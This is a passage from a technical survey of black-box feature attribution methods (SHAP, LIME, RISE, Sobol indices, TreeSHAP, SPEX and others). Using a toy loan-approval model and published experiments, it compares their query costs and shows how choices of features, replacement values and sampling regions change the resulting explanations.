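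Some evidence suggests that the choice of method matters to the people who read explanations. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compares SHAP (the general name for Lundberg and Lee's methods), LIME and anchors on three programs that judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. One test mixed sentences from human and machine texts, and an explanation succeeded if its highest-ranked word came from the kind of text the detector had named. SHAP did best across the automated tests of faithfulness and stability, and it helped participants most in predicting a detector's decisions. Participants rated LIME's explanations the most useful, but they predicted the detectors' decisions less accurately after seeing them. Some of the faithfulness tests delete words, and Schoenegger and colleagues warn that a detector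 may treat missing words as a clue to whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

### Random masks for images

For an image, the number of possible sets is far larger. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 2^50,176 of them if each pixel can be kept or blacked out. RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, multiplies the image by random masks and scores each pixel λ by the average output over the masks that keep it:

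importance(λ) ≈ [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ).

Here N is the number of masks, I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image under mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if the mask keeps pixel λ and 0 if it removes it, and E[M] is the probability of keeping a pixel. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the score as the mean prediction when a pixel is included, if we ignore the partly dimmed pixels that smoothing produces.

If the masks keep each field of the loan application with probability one half, RISE gives a score of 1 to g, 3/4 to a and b, and 5/8 to each of the seven fields that have no effect. The 5/8 is the model's overall approval rate, so only the differences between scores are informative. Subtracting it leaves 3/8 for g and 1/8 each for a and b, which are half the coefficients of the unweighted linear fit. With masks of this kind, the two methods always rank features in the same order.

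Petsiuk and colleagues reduce the number of possible masks by drawing them on a coarse grid, enlarging them smoothly and shifting them by a random distance. A 7 × 7 grid allows about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ patterns before shifting. The method makes sampling practical but treats neighbouring pixels as a group.

Fel and colleagues instead use Sobol indices, which come from the study of physical and economic models and measure how much of the output's variance each feature accounts for. The total index of feature i is

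Tᵢ = E[variance of f when only feature i varies] / Var(f),

where the average is over the values of all the other features. With "yes" and "no" equally likely, the variance of the lender's output is 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/64. Varying g changes the output unless a and b are both "yes", which leaves three quarters of cases, and in each of them the variance is 1/4. The index of g is therefore (3/4 × 1/4) / (15/64) = 0.8. Varying a matters only when g is "no" and b is "yes", so a gets 4/15, or about 0.27, and b gets the same.

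The same queries also give a first-order index, which leaves out interactions with other features. It is 0.6 for g and 0.07 for a, so three quarters of the influence of income depends on the values of the other fields. Because variance has no sign, a Sobol index cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Fel and colleagues offer a version that takes the sign from occlusion, but this would fail for our applicant because occlusion gives zero for every field.

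To estimate the total indices, the method draws two lists of N masks. For each image region, it copies the first list and replaces only that region's values with those from the second. Half the average squared difference between the outputs for the first list and for the copy estimates the numerator of that region's total index. Fel and colleagues use the same scheme for both kinds of index. It requires N(d + 2) queries for d regions, or 3,936 queries with N = 32 and an 11 × 11 grid.

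### What precision costs

The table gives the exact results for the loan application and the number of queries each takes.

| Method | g | a | b | Each other field | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Shapley values | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 1,024 |
| RISE | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1,024 |
| Total Sobol indices | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 | 1,024 |

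Every method here except occlusion can require 2ⁿ queries for an exact answer, because features can interact. An additive model has no interactions, so occlusion, the linear fit and the Shapley value all agree, and n + 1 queries are enough to compute them exactly. An explainer who does not know that the model is additive has to sample.

The usual way to estimate Shapley values is to switch the features on in a random sample of orders rather than all of them. For g, a random order gives 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is 0.47. The typical error of an average over m orders is 0.47/√m, or about 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. Each extra decimal place therefore requires a hundred times as many queries.

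For the lender, 100 orders take about 900 queries, nearly as many as the exact answer. Sampling saves many queries only when there are more features. With 60 fields, 100 orders take about 5,900 queries and the exact answer takes about 10¹⁸, while the sampling error for a field like g stays the same. The number of queries sampling needs for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of features rather than exponentially.

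How long these queries take depends on the model. Using 5,000 samples on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest (a vote among decision trees) in under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around 10 minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Sampling error is one reason to expect two runs on the same input to differ.

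Fel and colleagues measured how quickly image explanations stabilize as queries are added. For each of 500 images, they produced an importance map with 10,000 queries, then compared its ranking of regions with the ranking from fewer queries. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol indices and 0.65 for RISE, where 1 means identical rankings. After 7,000, it was 0.97 and 0.73. A RISE map made with the recommended 8,000 queries may therefore still contain substantial noise.

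That noise had little effect on the deletion test, where a lower score is better. On a standard image classifier, RISE scored 0.127 with 8,000 queries and Sobol indices scored 0.121 with 3,936, while deleting pixels at random scored 0.235. With only 492 queries, the Sobol method scored 0.151, which keeps about three quarters of its advantage over random deletion. A rough ranking of regions may be good enough for this test, even if the importance estimates for individual regions are unreliable.

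A more elaborate method does not always do better. When Fel and colleagues deleted words from film reviews, occlusion beat both versions of their Sobol method. On a BERT language model they had trained to classify the reviews, occlusion scored 0.531 and the better Sobol version 0.598 (lower is again better). Occlusion also beat the four gradient-based methods in the comparison. Fel and colleagues attribute the result to their masks, which removed half the words on average and so often removed the decisive ones. When they removed far fewer words, the Sobol score fell to 0.527. As with LIME's σ, the result depended on how much the queries differed from the original text.

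### Exact values from the structure of a tree

An explainer who can read a decision tree does not need to sample. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values from a tree's splits and leaves.

The lender's model, written as a tree, tests g first and approves if the answer is "yes". Otherwise it tests a and then b, and approves if both are "yes". The explainer can treat the two end points that lead to approval separately. The first depends on g alone, so g gets 1. An application reaches the second only if a and b are present and g is absent. For this end point the Shapley formula gives 1/6 to a, 1/6 to b and −1/3 to g, because adding a guarantor sends the application to the first end point instead. The totals are 2/3 for g and 1/6 each for a and b, as before. The calculation used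 no queries and did not involve the other seven fields, since the tree does not test them.

TreeSHAP does this for all end points in one pass by tracking how many sets of each size lead down each branch. For T trees with at most L end points, a depth of D and n features, its running time grows with T × L × D², while that of the direct calculation grows with T × L × 2ⁿ. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. An exact calculation from queries alone would need about 10³⁰ queries.

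Reading the tree directly removes sampling error, but the explainer still has to choose how to fill in an absent feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP comes in two versions. One fills in the feature according to how the training data split at each test, and the other takes values from a reference dataset. The two can give different answers for the same tree, even though each is exact under its own definition of absence.

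The method also doesn't carry over to neural networks in general. Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values for a network's components into values for the whole network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the combined values as exact for simple networks with a single reference input and as a heuristic for more complex ones.

### Language models behind an interface

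Most of these methods assume that a query returns a number, but a language model returns text. The explainer therefore has to choose a score, and the attribution measures how each feature affects that score. A common choice is the probability the model assigns to its original answer when part of the prompt is missing. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this score that adjusts for the length of the answer. Using this kind of score makes the method grey-box, because the interface must return probabilities for text the caller supplies. If the interface returns only text, the explainer has to generate new answers and measure how similar they are to the original.

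A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose it recommends approval in 70 per cent of its answers to a full prompt and 60 per cent when one sentence is missing. One answer to each version reveals almost nothing about this difference. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.05, an explainer needs about 180 answers to each version. Occlusion on a prompt of 15 sentences then takes about 2,900 queries instead of 16, and the explainer usually pays for each one.

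*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method built around this variation, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, which measures the influence of each token (a word, number or punctuation mark). The method samples 40 answers to the original prompt, replaces one token with a near-synonym and samples 40 more. A separate model converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the method compares the two groups. It then shuffles the answers between the groups 500 times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large. With three substitutes for each token, a prompt of 50 tokens requires 6,040 answers if the explainer reuses the original 40.

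In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is stable, but the test is also strict. It averages the p-values over three substitutes for each word, so a word passes at the 5 per cent level only if every substitute passes or comes close. Word rankings agreed little between models, with a correlation of 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. That could reflect real differences or noise, and the correlation fluctuated when the samples were small. Rauba and colleagues report no comparison with other methods because they consider the task new. Another limitation is that replacing a word with a near-synonym tests how sensitive the answer is to wording, which differs from testing what the word's presence contributed.

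### Assuming few interactions

Methods that score single words can mislead when words interact. Kang and colleagues found that these methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails" in the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and so miss the double negative. Earlier methods for scoring combinations of features examined every combination up to a chosen size, and could handle only about 20 features.

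SPEX (Spectral Explainer) writes the output as a sum of effects, one for each possible group of features. The lender's model has 1,024 groups, but only eight have an effect, and those contain no features other than g, a and b. SPEX assumes that language models are similarly sparse. It designs its masks so that each measured total combines the effects of many groups. Since few effects are large, most totals contain at most one large effect. Further masks reverse the sign of that effect or leave it unchanged, depending on which features are in the group. The pattern of reversals identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy line.

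A set of 100 features contains about 79 million groups of up to five. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX searches them with roughly 20,000 queries. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to inputs of about 1,000 features and predicted the models' outputs on randomly masked prompts up to 20 per cent better than methods that score features singly. They also used it to examine reasoning errors by GPT-4o mini, a model available only through an interface.

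Twenty thousand queries is still a lot for one answer. ProxySPEX cuts the number to about a tenth by adding a second assumption, that a large group has an important effect only if smaller groups within it do too. It queries the model on random masks, fits a set of decision trees to the outputs and reads the important groups off the trees. Like TreeSHAP, it benefits from a structure that a program can read, but it builds that structure from queries. In tests on four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15 to 25 per cent better than a linear fit, and it kept improving with more queries after the linear fit had stopped. These tests used about 4,100 to 16,400 queries for a 256-word film review.

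Butler and colleagues checked the second assumption on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature from one of the most important groups, the remaining group was also important more than 80 per cent of the time. The assumption can fail, for example when a model's answer depends on whether an odd number of five particular words are present. No smaller group of those words then has any effect, so the trees cannot use smaller groups to find the full one.

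These tests score explanations by R², the share of the variation in the output that the explanation predicts under random masking, and this measure also favours some explanations over others. Butler and colleagues report that SHAP can score below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. On the lender's model, the Shapley values score 0.64 and the unweighted linear fit scores 0.73, the highest possible for a linear explanation. The Shapley values are still exactly right by their own definition, which gives extra weight to inputs with almost all or almost no features present. A low R² shows that an attribution predicts the model's output poorly on half-masked inputs, but the attribution may have been intended for a different use.

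### Training an explainer in advance

Another way to save queries is to make most of them before any explanation is needed. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) first collect answers from the language model they want to explain. They train a small network to tell real pairs of prompt and answer from mismatched ones. A second network, the explainer, then learns to pick out the prompt sentences that make a given sentence of the answer fit. This takes 20,000 queries, after which each explanation needs none. Their version of LIME uses 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences, so the trained explainer uses fewer queries in total after 20 such prompts.

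The test used biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. Each explanation names the facts behind one sentence of a biography. The model then writes one new text from those facts alone and another from the remaining facts, and a separate program judges how far each text supports the original sentence. The score is the difference between the two levels of support. For Llama-3.1-8B, the trained explainer scored 0.108, LIME 0.131 and random selection −0.244. Grey-box access to the model's probabilities raised LIME's score slightly, to 0.149.

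Other measures of similarity produced very different gaps between the methods. When the test compared the meaning of sentences numerically, LIME scored 0.301 and the trained explainer 0.023. When it used the model's probabilities, matching the words of each fact to those of the sentence scored 0.725, compared with 0.421 for LIME and 0.124 for the trained explainer. Rezaee and colleagues prefer the first measure and attribute the success of word matching to shared vocabulary. But when the task is to restate listed facts, shared vocabulary is good evidence of where a sentence came from, and word matching needs no queries.

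Asking the model to rate the importance of each fact also gave mixed results. Llama's own ratings scored 0.066 on the first measure, while Gemma-2-9B's own ratings scored 0.289, higher than any other black-box method for that model.

The number of queries saved also depends on which method the trained explainer is compared with. Occlusion with access to probabilities scored 0.123 for Llama and needs only about 16 queries for a 15-sentence prompt, so the explainer would have to handle about 1,250 prompts before it used fewer queries overall. Without probabilities, occlusion needs repeated answers, so the explainer would reach that point after fewer prompts. The explainer is also specific to one model and one kind of task, so it may need retraining if the developer replaces the model behind the interface. Rezaee and colleagues describe its output as observational and not causal. The explainer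 has learned which prompt sentences usually accompany which answers, but it does not test how removing a sentence would affect the particular answer being explained.

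## How heuristics that narrow the search change the explanation

Estimating an attribution requires first deciding which parts of the input count as features, what value replaces an absent feature, and which inputs to query. These decisions make the search feasible, but each may change the explanation. Premise 3 of the argument for access to internals is that such heuristics can distort an explanation. The lender example shows how this happens, and experiments on real classifiers give some idea of how much it matters.

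### Grouping features

Treating several parts of the input as one feature can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, calculate the reduction for a collection of Wikipedia passages. The average passage has 137.7 words, so there are 2^137.7, or about 2.8 × 10⁴¹, ways to keep some words and remove the rest. It has only 5.1 sentences, which gives about 34 combinations. Twenty queries can cover 58 per cent of the sentence combinations but almost none of the word combinations.

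The paper that proposed the sentence-based method compared it with LIME on classifiers that judge whether a passage answers a question, where the correct explanation is the sentence containing the answer. With 10 queries per explanation, the sentence-based method scored 88.6 out of 100 for one classifier. LIME, which removed single words and added up their scores for each sentence, scored 37.7 with 10 queries and 58.0 with 100. But because the correct explanation is always a sentence, this test favours a method that works in sentences, and it cannot measure what is lost by grouping words into sentences.

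When the explanation is a whole sentence, it no longer identifies the word that mattered. For a negative film review, LIME picks out "worst", while the sentence-based method picks out a whole sentence about the worst villain. Rychener and colleagues count the added context as an advantage. But the classifier in this example works from word counts, which don't show which noun "worst" describes, so the context helps the reader understand the review but not the classifier.

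Grouping can also reduce a feature's credit to zero. Suppose the explainer treats the loan applicant's high income (a) and guarantor (g) as one unit. With "no" as the replacement value, this unit is enough for approval. The absence of a past default (b) is not enough by itself, and it adds nothing once the unit is present. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for the unit and 0 for b, which had 1/6 when the fields were separate. If the explainer groups a with b instead, the pair and g each get 1/2, down from 2/3 for g. These values are exact, so further queries would not change them.

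Grouping fields sometimes reveals more than it hides. Occlusion gave every field of this application a score of zero when it removed them one at a time. But removing a and g together leads to a refusal, so occlusion on the grouped fields detects this dependence.

Pixels in an image have to be grouped in some way, because changing one pixel rarely affects the output. Most programs divide the image into a grid or into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. This causes problems when a classifier recognises an object by its outline, since an edge is a contrast between neighbouring pixels and may not belong to any one patch. Suppose the complete outline adds 0.6 to the classifier's score and a strip of grass adds 0.3. If one patch contains the whole outline, it ranks first. If the patch boundaries cut the outline into three pieces and the classifier needs all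 of them, each piece gets a Shapley value of 0.2 and the grass ranks first. A boundary that runs exactly along the outline causes a different problem, because blacking out the object can leave a silhouette with the same outline.

*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) reports that attributions are scattered or diluted when an image is divided into either grids or standard superpixels, and proposes segments that match meaningful parts of the image. Its evidence on this point is a visual comparison of heat maps.

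In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sort scanned pages into categories such as invoices and budgets, then explained its decisions with LIME. Earlier research had found that networks trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. When the features were boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. When a standard superpixel program produced the features instead, LIME ranked the code in the top five on only five of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39.

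Telnoff and colleagues explain that a superpixel tends to merge a code with the surrounding background because the code is small. But the comparison starts from pages on which the text boxes had already succeeded, so it does not show how often superpixels find a code that the boxes miss. The boxes also cannot give credit to anything outside them, such as a logo or a margin, even if the network relied on it.

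Larger samples made repeated runs agree more closely, but they could not separate a code from the background in the same patch. Smaller patches could do so but required more queries. When the researchers added a fine grid to the text boxes, the average rank correlation between runs fell from 0.93 to 0.62.

The choice of segments and samples can matter more than the attribution formula, which usually receives more attention. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of segments, samples and formulas on 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. They ran the deletion test twice, starting with the most important pixels and then with the least, and scored each explanation by the difference in the classifier's average confidence. With thousands of random samples, the formulas of LIME, SHAP, RISE and a method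 based on average differences all scored between 24.0 and 25.8 per cent. When the samples removed as few or as many segments as possible, the average-difference formula's score fell from 25.6 to 14.7 per cent. The formula mattered when there were few queries. With 50 random samples, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 per cent and the other two 16.0, probably because LIME and SHAP fit a linear model to 49 segments, which leaves about as many unknowns as results.

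Researchers have tried several ways to find better segments. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four superpixel programs on biological images and found that the areas LIME marked as relevant varied strongly between them. They judged the programs by agreement with areas a person had marked, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users outline segments themselves, for instance around a skin lesion. This keeps the lesion in one segment, but users will only outline things they suspect are relevant.

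*ShapBPT* (2026) divides the image step by step along boundaries in the image itself. Each split takes two queries, and the method always splits the region with the largest total attribution, where queries are likely to be most useful. But if one half of a region raises the score and the other half lowers it by the same amount, the region's total is zero, and the method may run out of queries before splitting it.

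### Replacement values

Replacing absent features with a fixed value saves queries because the explainer queries the model only once for each set of features, instead of averaging its outputs over every value the absent features could take. But every attribution then becomes a comparison with that fixed value.

In the lender example, "no" stood for absence in every field. Suppose the explainer instead sets an absent income field to "high", because that is typical of applicants, and keeps "no" for the rest. The model now receives a high income whether the field is present or absent, so the Shapley value of a is 0. Either a guarantor or no past default is enough for approval, so g and b get 1/2 each. The value of b has risen from 1/6 to 1/2, although the model and the applicant haven't changed.

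The same thing happens with other kinds of input. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that a pixel gets no credit if it matches its replacement value. If the replacement is the average colour, parts of the image close to that colour will look unimportant. They also describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the replacement value. If the code for "male" is 0, a male person's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the code is 1 and the model's weights are adjusted to keep its predictions the same, the attribution is −10.

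Another method fills in absent features with values from real cases and averages the outputs. Suppose 5 per cent of the lender's applicants have a guarantor, 50 per cent have high incomes and 60 per cent have no past default, and these three features are independent. The table compares the resulting Shapley values with those from the two fixed replacements.

| Value of an absent field | g | a | b |
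|---|---|---|---|
| "No" in every field | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| "High" for income, "no" elsewhere | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Drawn at random from applicants | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The last row adds up to about 0.67 instead of 1 because the lender approves 33.5 per cent of random applicants, and the attributions cover only the remainder.

Averaging avoids dependence on a single value, but the explainer still has to decide how to draw the values. The marginal method, which is simpler, draws them without regard to the features that are present. As *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes, this breaks the dependencies between features and can produce implausible cases, such as one person's height with another person's weight. The conditional method draws only values that fit the features already present, which makes the cases more realistic but gives credit to features the model never uses. Chen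 and colleagues cite a model of mortality risk that does not use body mass index. The index still comes out as important under conditional Shapley values because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use.

Both results are arithmetically correct. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for finding which features a model's formula uses, and conditional values for finding which information its predictions depend on. A lender's regulator might prefer conditional values because they can expose a field that stands in for ethnicity, while a programmer looking for a fault would want marginal values.

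### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing values or removing words often produces inputs unlike any in the training data. Rychener and colleagues imagine a classifier that judges the sentiment of every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer if a text has no verb. If an explainer deletes "was" from "The food was nice", the answer flips and "was" appears decisive, but the flip reveals nothing about how the classifier handles ordinary sentences.

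*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out other parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy". An attribution method would treat the masked areas as evidence of a tumour, when the classifier may have been reacting only to the black patches.

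Replacing the features does cause the output to change, as Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, so one could object that an explanation should report this as the model's real behaviour. They reply that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends heavily on things such as the random numbers from which training started. Two models that behave almost identically on ordinary text could therefore receive different explanations.

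To compare replacement methods, Hase and colleagues trained copies of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, from ten random starting points. The tasks were to judge how two sentences are logically related and to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured the models' accuracy. They removed the same tokens under every method, so differences in accuracy between methods reflect the replacement and not the loss of information.

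The best methods were replacing tokens with a special placeholder and hiding them from the model's attention mechanism, which passes information between words. Hiding tokens requires control over the model's internal processing, which an outside user rarely has. For BERT on film reviews, replacing the numbers that represent a token with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the placeholder. For RoBERTa, deleting tokens gave accuracy up to 4.72 points lower than hiding them.

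One response to the problem is to have a language model propose plausible words for the gaps. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) combines this idea with occlusion. It calculates a word's importance as the original output minus the average output over the proposed replacements, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose the classifier gives "The food was nice" a score of 1, and gives 1 to positive replacements for the last word and 0 to the rest. If the proposals are positive 70 per cent of the time, "nice" gets an importance of 0.3. The attribution therefore partly measures how predictable the word is. If the surrounding text makes a positive word almost certain, the importance of "nice" falls towards zero, even if the classifier uses only that word.

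In Hase and colleagues' experiment, averaging over a language model's proposals for the missing text regularly left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, even though the proposals looked natural. One possible reason is that a language model filling many gaps at once may write a different message, so the classifier receives false evidence rather than less evidence.

Their preferred remedy is to also train the model on inputs with most of the tokens removed. This improved accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points, almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods, and reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average. However, it requires retraining the model, and the explanation then describes the retrained model. An auditor of a system already in use would need the developer to have trained it this way.

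Removing whole sentences disturbs a text less than removing scattered words. Rychener and colleagues compared BERT's numerical representations of 10,000 passages before and after removing text. Removing a sentence shifted the representations by 4.1 on their measure of distance, compared with 8.6 for the same number of random words. In a second test, a program could hardly tell passages with a missing sentence from complete ones unless it used RoBERTa's representations.

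Sridhar and colleagues correct the model's outputs without changing the model. Their method, MCal, rescales and shifts the scores for the possible classes so that a masked input tends to get the same class as the complete one. In tests on medical images, questions and tables, it often left less bias than retraining or redesigning the model. MCal needs access to these scores, which some interfaces do not provide. Their measure of bias compares only how often each class appears. A classifier that labelled half the scans "healthy" both before and after masking would count as unbiased, even if masking changed which scans got that label.

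Explanations built on unnatural inputs can also be manipulated, because a model can behave differently on those inputs than on the ones people submit.

### The sampling region and the form of the surrogate

A surrogate model only needs to match the original model in a region around the input, which makes it easier to fit. LIME usually defines this region by distance, but a user who knows something about the data can define it by rules instead. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, a tool that accepts such rules as logical formulas, samples almost uniformly from the inputs that satisfy them, and fits a linear model to the original model's outputs.

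The main example is a model that predicts whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. LIME changes each field independently, so it may generate a client whom the bank has never contacted but whose last contact had a known outcome. Rules can exclude such clients, along with married students and other combinations that should not occur in the data. For one client, the five most important features without rules were the length of the last call, a housing loan and three fields about earlier contacts. With the rules, the number of calls in the current campaign and a personal loan replaced two of the fields about earlier contacts.

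The two surrogates agreed with the model about equally often, with a fidelity of 0.91 without rules and 0.90 with them. But each was scored on its own region, so comparing the scores does not establish which explanation is better for this client.

Narrowing the region further raised fidelity. Averaged over 100 clients and 10 models, fidelity was 0.89 with the basic rules and 0.98 when the user also limited the region to clients with no earlier contact. In a second dataset, a surrogate for the predicted incomes of men without a college degree scored 0.68, compared with 0.98 when the region included only men with no information on capital gains or losses. A simple model can describe a smaller and more uniform group more accurately, but its explanation applies to fewer people and cannot show the effect of the features that define the group. For example, the three contact fields never vary among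 clients with no earlier contact, so the explanation cannot show whether the absence of contact affected the decision.

In the lender example, limiting the region to applicants with the same guarantor status also hides the fact that the guarantor matters. If the region includes only applicants with a guarantor, the model approves all of them and every coefficient is zero. If it includes only applicants without one, an unweighted linear fit gives coefficients of 1/2 for both a and b.

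The form of the surrogate can also hide how a model uses its inputs. Suppose a fraud filter flags a payment when exactly one of two fields, the buyer's country and the card's country, is "abroad". Over the four equally likely combinations, a linear fit gives both fields a coefficient of zero. More queries would only make that result more certain, but a small decision tree would describe the rule exactly. Shrotri and colleagues treat low fidelity as a sign that the user should change either the region or the type of surrogate.

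Hase and colleagues found a related weakness when they looked for small sets of words that preserve a model's confidence. With each method limited to a similar number of passes through the model, typically 1,000, choosing the best of many randomly drawn sets beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons. LIME builds its set from the words with the highest individual scores, which can fail when words matter only in combination. The random search also had an advantage because it selected sets using the same measure used to compare the methods. LIME often did better than the random search at finding words whose removal lowers confidence.

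### Searching through descriptions in ordinary language

An explainer can also search over descriptions in words instead of arrangements of pixels. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches over descriptions of up to 20 words to find out what an image classifier associates with a class, such as "snorkel". The method needs only the classifier's probabilities.

The search begins with a phrase such as "a picture of a random object". An image generator turns the phrase into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability that the picture shows a snorkel. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and converts the result into written advice, such as to keep making small changes or to try another subject. One language model uses the advice to criticise the phrase, and another rewrites it. The program keeps the most successful phrases, tests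 their words one at a time, and reports the words that produce the highest probabilities on their own.

The search for one class can take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each on two high-end processors, or a little over four hours. Its success depends on its heuristics. In a test on 10 classes, the similarity between the reported words and the class name fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when the program did not keep its most successful phrases.

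UNBOX's results compare well with those of methods that read the weights. Carnemolla and colleagues measured how closely the reported words matched the names of 30 classes. For one classifier, UNBOX scored 0.64, while three methods with access to the weights scored 0.47, 0.60 and 0.77. For a classifier with a different architecture, UNBOX scored 0.49 and the other methods scored between 0.27 and 0.40. When the researchers compared the words with photographs of each class, UNBOX came third of the four methods for the first classifier and second for the other.

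An explanation can match the class name without being faithful. Carnemolla and colleagues found that one classifier recognised "space bar" from scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible. A correct explanation of this classifier would mention typing, so it would score lower on that match than one that only said "space bar".

The language models also bias the search towards things that are easy to name. The search worked poorly for howler monkeys, which appear in the training photographs against dense leaves. Carnemolla and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on textures and shapes that are hard to put into words, so rewriting the description barely changes the probability and gives the search little guidance. Common associations in the image generator could also mislead the search. If the generator adds water to every picture of a snorkel, a high probability for the word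 "snorkel" could come from the classifier's response to the snorkel or to the water. Testing the classifier on photographs of snorkels on dry land would help separate the two, but running more steps with the same generator would not.

### Inputs that the evaluator chooses

When Carnemolla and colleagues looked for misleading cues in a bird classifier, they started the search with "a picture of a bird". This focused the search on relevant pictures, and they found that the classifier associated waterbirds with water and landbirds with branches. But starting there also made them less likely to discover whether something other than a bird could trigger the same answer.

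Evaluators who write their own test inputs do the same thing less formally. They save queries by testing what they suspect, and may never test anything else. Suppose an evaluator who believes the lender decides on income and past defaults sets the guarantor field to "no" in every test. The evaluator could query all 512 such applications and find that the rule "approve if income is high and there is no past default" is right every time. But the rule is wrong about 384 of the 512 applications with a guarantor.

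Adding random inputs is an easy safeguard. A random application contradicts this rule with probability 384/1,024, or 37.5 per cent, so the chance that ten of them all miss the error is less than 1 per cent. This works because the error is common. It would fail for the hidden-pattern model, because neither inputs chosen from the evaluator's expectations nor a modest random sample would be likely to include one that the model approves.

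### Estimation error and changed questions

Chen and colleagues separate the choice of how to remove features from the choice of how to estimate the resulting Shapley values. The same separation applies to the other heuristics. The difference between a reported attribution and the one a user wanted is the sum of two parts:

(estimate − exact answer to the question asked) + (exact answer to the question asked − exact answer to the question intended).

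The first part is estimation error, which an unbiased sampling method reduces as the number of queries grows. The second part arises when the program computes a different value from the one the user wants, and more queries do not reduce it. Suppose a user wants g's Shapley value with "no" as the replacement for every field. That value is 2/3, but the program uses "high" as the replacement for income. In a random order of the fields, g's contribution is now 1 or 0 with equal probability, so sampling more orders brings the estimate closer to 1/2 instead of 2/3.

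Repeating the calculation with new random samples shows how large the estimation error is, but not whether a heuristic has changed the question being answered. In Telnoff and colleagues' experiment, LIME's rankings with the standard superpixel program had an average correlation of 0.79 between runs, but the segments often hid the identification code. They write that changing the segments "changes the explanation problem itself". To find out whether such a choice matters, an explainer has to vary it and compare the results.

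Reducing some errors requires more data rather than more queries. Conditional Shapley values depend on how features occur together among real applicants, and few applicants may match on many fields at once. Querying the lender's model more often doesn't show how features occur together, and neither does reading its weights.

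## What a gradient costs and what it shows

Black-box methods need shortcuts because each query returns only one output. An explainer who has the weights can compute the gradient, which contains a number for every feature and takes only a few times as much compute as running the model once. Casper and colleagues base premise 4, that internals reduce the need for heuristics, partly on methods that use gradients. How well gradients support this premise depends on how much an explainer can learn from them about a decision, as well as on how little compute they take.

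### Computing every derivative in one backward pass

A derivative measures the effect of a small change, but the lender's rule accepts only "yes" or "no". The formula

f = g + ab − gab

extends the rule to every value between 0 ("no") and 1 ("yes"). It matches the original rule whenever all the fields are 0 or 1.

Suppose g = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. A program can compute f in four operations. Reverse-mode differentiation stores the result of each operation, then works backwards from the output to find how fast f changes with each stored number.

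| Operation | Result | Rate at which f changes with this result |
|---|---|---|
| u = a × b | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| v = g × u | 0.08 | −1 |
| w = g + u | 0.6 | 1 |
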